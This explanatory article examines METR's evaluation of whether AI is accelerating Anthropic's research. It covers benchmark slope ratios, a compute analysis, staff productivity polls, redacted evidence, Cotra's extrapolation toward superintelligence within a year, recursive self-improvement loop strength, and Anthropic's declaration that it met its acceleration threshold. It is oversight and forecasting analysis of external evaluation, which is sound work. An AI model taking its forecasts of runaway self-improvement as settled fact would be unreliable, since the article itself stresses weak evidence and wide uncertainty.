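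The analysis included three models that Anthropic had not released. METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that their training finished in July, August–September and September–October, respectively. Anthropic had given a ratio of 1.7 in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

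The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with the interval, but the extra models help show what kind of change occurred. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could fit a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview, with progress at the old rate before and after it.

In April, Claude Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the old trend. If this had been a one-time jump and progress had then returned to the old rate, Anthropic would still have been about five months ahead in October. But a year of progress at 1.9 times the old rate produces a lead of about 11 months, so later models must have extended the lead. One lucky score or one unusually large training run can't explain all of it.

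Claude Mythos Preview might explain part of the speedup, however. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for the jump, he reads the scores as showing progress only 1.4 times as fast as before. As a rough check, subtracting Mythos's five months from the 11-month lead leaves six months gained in a year, or 1.5 times the old pace. This probably subtracts too much, because it assumes that none of the model's lead came from faster research.

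Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores are the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic did not redact, not the main reason for its conclusion. Rodriguez adds that METR says it took the doubling more seriously because of the redacted evidence. Ord's objection therefore weakens the public case for a doubling more than METR's own case. Ord's figure of 1.4 is also within the range that METR considers plausible.

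### A slow starting point

METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline for judging Anthropic's current pace. Epoch AI found that reasoning models had already sped up progress across the industry during 2024, so most of the baseline comes after that change. Reasoning models alone are therefore unlikely to explain the later acceleration.

METR acknowledges that Anthropic's own progress may still have been unusually slow during those years. For example, a company that gained 14 index points a year in the baseline period and 27 in the latest year would have a slope ratio of 1.9. If the baseline period was unusually slow and the company's normal pace was 18 points a year, the ratio should be only 1.5.

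There are signs of such a slow spell. No Claude model set a record on Epoch AI's index between June 2024 and June 2026, and Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when METR compares the company with its competitors instead of its own past. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models may have been less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the finding against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

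Anthropic's threshold also depends on the baseline. As Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the policy compares the current pace with the company's fastest extended progress without significant help from AI. If Anthropic progressed faster in some earlier period than its average from March 2024 to October 2025, doubling that average would not be enough to reach the threshold.

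### Ruling out training compute

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic is using more compute than before, but the old trend already included steady growth in compute, so compute could explain the acceleration only if its growth had sped up.

The old AECI line rose by about 13.6 points a year, so a pace 1.9 times as fast adds about 12.2 points a year. The two calibrations from the estimates of software efficiency give about 4 or 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute. If AECI points behave like points on Epoch AI's index, the extra 12.2 points would need about 21 times the expected compute with the first calibration and 6.6 times with the second. The industry's compute usually grows fivefold a year, so by this rough calculation it would have had to grow roughly 100-fold or 33-fold in the year.

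An increase of that size would be hard to miss in the records METR saw. A smaller increase could still have contributed, as in Ord's argument about Mythos. METR's statement also covers only training compute. A laboratory that gives its researchers more compute for experiments can find better methods faster, even if its training runs grow at the usual rate.

### Why METR credits AI with about 80%

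METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI, though it considers this number very uncertain. The 80% refers to the increase in pace, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2:

| Current pace (old pace = 1) | Increase due to AI | Pace without that increase | Effect of AI on the pace |
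|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.24 | 1.06 | 1.2× |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.7× |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.1× |

By METR's central estimates, AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. AI's full effect could be larger, because the old pace already included any help from earlier models.

METR thinks other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. A hiring spree, a new source of data or a major research advance could each have started it. Anthropic took a similar view in its August Risk Report. It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but called its models "a key factor" in the faster trend continuing.

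METR argues that AI plays a larger role today on the grounds that the faster pace has lasted. A single research advance would give only a one-off jump, so staying at twice the old rate takes a steady supply of advances. Anthropic's growing use of AI could provide the extra research effort. This argument works by elimination, so it is only as strong as METR's case against the alternatives, most of which Anthropic redacted.

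Some of the supporting evidence is public. In interviews, several researchers said AI had greatly sped up work in their areas. One described finding promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which worked. METR heard that AI mainly assists researchers and rarely contributes on its own, but saw early signs of independent contributions in several parts of the training process.

The acceleration also started around when Claude became able to write code for hours without help. But models from October 2025 came from research in the preceding months, when Claude was less capable, so the timing is weak evidence of how the acceleration began. It fits better with METR's view that AI's contribution has grown since then.

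### Staff who feel 12 times as productive

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model in October estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. They had given half that figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain is not the same as faster progress for the company.

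The second problem is that even accurate answers would not settle the pace of progress, because estimates differ on how much a given uplift increases it. Anthropic estimated in April that doubling the pace takes a 40-fold uplift, which implies that a 12-fold uplift would make progress 1.6 times as fast. Greenblatt's estimate implies that it would be 2.7 times as fast. Both results are within METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so the polls would be consistent with almost any conclusion that METR considered plausible.

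### Reasons the estimate could be wrong

The AECI mostly covers tasks that software or a language model can grade. METR therefore limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks" and warns that messier work may not have sped up as much. Naam supports this warning with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that the 80% time horizon of OpenAI's agents on real research tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. His argument uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail, so it supports caution about benchmarks in general but doesn't directly contradict METR's finding.

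Benchmarks can also miss real progress. METR notes that improvement in models' mathematics scores has not sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems. METR thinks its estimate might be too low because the AECI has at times grown more slowly than models' real-world effects, and because some of Anthropic's growth rates have recently increased again. An average since October 2025 would then understate the current pace, which further automation of research could raise even more.

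METR thinks the estimate might be too high, partly because the baseline is slow and partly because METR may have underrated causes other than AI. In the second case, the total acceleration could be right but AI's share of it wrong.

### What readers can't check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could publish its overall conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public version includes a table of the key evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss.

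Readers can see the slope ratio, the summary of the interviews and METR's conclusions, but not most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, the analysis of possible bottlenecks or the forecasts for future models. METR says that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. Other experts might therefore have reached different conclusions if they had seen it. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

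Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster and increase the risks METR was worried about. He acknowledged that the information was also commercially sensitive. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace, and of where it stood against its safety policy, in the coming weeks.

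METR negotiated different terms for a separate arrangement that Anthropic announced in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have office space at the company and access to many internal systems. Anthropic can require only narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what they cover. Readers would still not see the redacted evidence, but they would know which redactions METR considered unjustified.

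METR also reviewed the research section of Anthropic's August Risk Report, after reading the public and private versions, and published its review. Anthropic wrote in the public version that leading indicators showed an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Anthropic's wording was accurate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.2. METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall.

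### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. In her model, effective compute grows through both training compute and better methods, and the two growth rates add on a logarithmic scale. Suppose each used to contribute half of Anthropic's progress. If training compute keeps growing at the old rate, better methods have to arrive three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. More generally, if better methods used to contribute a share s of progress, they have to arrive 1 + 1/s times as fast.

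To turn this into an uplift for researchers, Cotra uses a formula like the one Kwa took from Greenblatt, but with an exponent of 0.5 for both labour and experiment compute. If experiment compute doesn't grow any faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the required speed-up. The answer depends heavily on how much of the earlier progress came from better methods:

| Share of earlier progress from better methods | Speed-up needed in finding them | Labour uplift needed |
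|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 2.5× | about 6× |
| Half | 3× | 9× |
| One-fifth | 6× | 36× |

Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 a reasonable speed-up for better methods. She widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain, which gives a labour uplift of 4 to 9. The last row of the table uses the lowest labour share consistent with the evidence on software efficiency, and its result is close to the 40-fold uplift Anthropic estimated in April. Much of the gap between Cotra and Anthropic could therefore come from different views of how much compute contributes.

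She then accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. After several months of acceleration, she thinks the uplift may need to be about tenfold. This would be like giving every researcher ten days of working time for each calendar day. It would help much more than hiring nine extra people per researcher, because large teams lose time to coordination.

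Cotra notes that her figure is surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain reported in Anthropic's polls. The agreement adds little support for her figure, since METR gave the polls little weight and other reasonable assumptions would have produced an uplift of 6 or 36.

Her most dramatic claim is that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. In Rodriguez's illustration of compounding, Anthropic has just made two years of progress in one year, the next two years' worth could take six months, the two after that three months, and the two after that six weeks. If the time kept halving, the total would be 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … months, which never exceeds 12. Progress would become infinitely fast within a year, so something has to break the pattern before then, and the disagreement is about how far progress would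 go first.

### Feedback that can double the pace without sustaining itself

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues put the loop strength at about 0.6, short of the 1 at which acceleration would sustain itself. At any strength below 1, the total gain is limited:

total gain = first gain / (1 − loop strength)

At a feedback strength of 0.6, an initial gain of 10% grows to 25% after many rounds, which is 2.5 times its original size. At a strength of two-thirds, it triples. Cotra thinks that doubling overall progress requires methods to improve faster by these same factors. Feedback well short of sustaining itself could therefore eventually produce the acceleration METR found, after which the pace would level off.

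In the newer polls, staff reported an uplift of 6 for Claude Mythos 5 and 12 for the best internal model in October. If Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its old rate for the roughly four months in between, it gained about 8.6 index points. That would mean uplift grew by about 8% per point, well below the roughly 15% at which acceleration would sustain itself. By the same calculation as before, the loop strength would be about 0.5. A loop strength of 1 would have required uplift to double within about 4.5 points.

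This calculation relies on weak polls and describes only the recent past. Cunningham and colleagues published their estimate in July, before METR's newest models had finished training, and they expected the loop to strengthen. METR's evidence that some growth rates have risen again would fit either a loop that is getting stronger or one that is still in its early rounds. If the next few models maintain a doubled pace without increasing it, that would count against Cotra's extrapolation.

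METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data, and found no evidence that any of these would be a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. It could not rule out much faster progress within six months.

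The report has already changed some forecasts. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz, and now says he was seriously wrong. Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and found that Claude could lead the company's research by mid-2027, though the figures may not keep rising so steeply.

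### A threshold that Anthropic expects to pass

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during these months, so it had to describe its risks in filings to investors. Zinner compares three versions of one paragraph. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" its threshold for AI-driven acceleration. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold.

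Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's newest released model, is dated the day before. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also judged that the model did not seem close to being able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers.

Both statements can be true because the pace of progress across models can meet the threshold even if no single model could replace the research staff. It is enough for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling. In the filing, Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

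Suppose a company's index scores rose by 14 points a year at the baseline pace and by 26 in the latest year. That is a little under 1.9 times the baseline, so the company hasn't observed a doubling. If it expects its next models to add another 16 points within six months, the expected pace is 32 points a year, or 2.3 times the baseline. The company can then declare the threshold met even though no existing model has raised the pace past twice the baseline.

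Taking expectations into account matters because benchmark scores lag behind the research that produces them. METR considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking it had not. Cotra, who had read only the public report, concluded four days before the November filing that Anthropic had already crossed it.

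The policy sets two further conditions. It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and METR's 80% estimate supports this. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues, which Anthropic in effect accepted when it declared the threshold met.

Readers can't assess the forecasts behind that decision because Anthropic redacted them from METR's report. On 12 November, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still assessing the data and what meeting the threshold implied. It did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.
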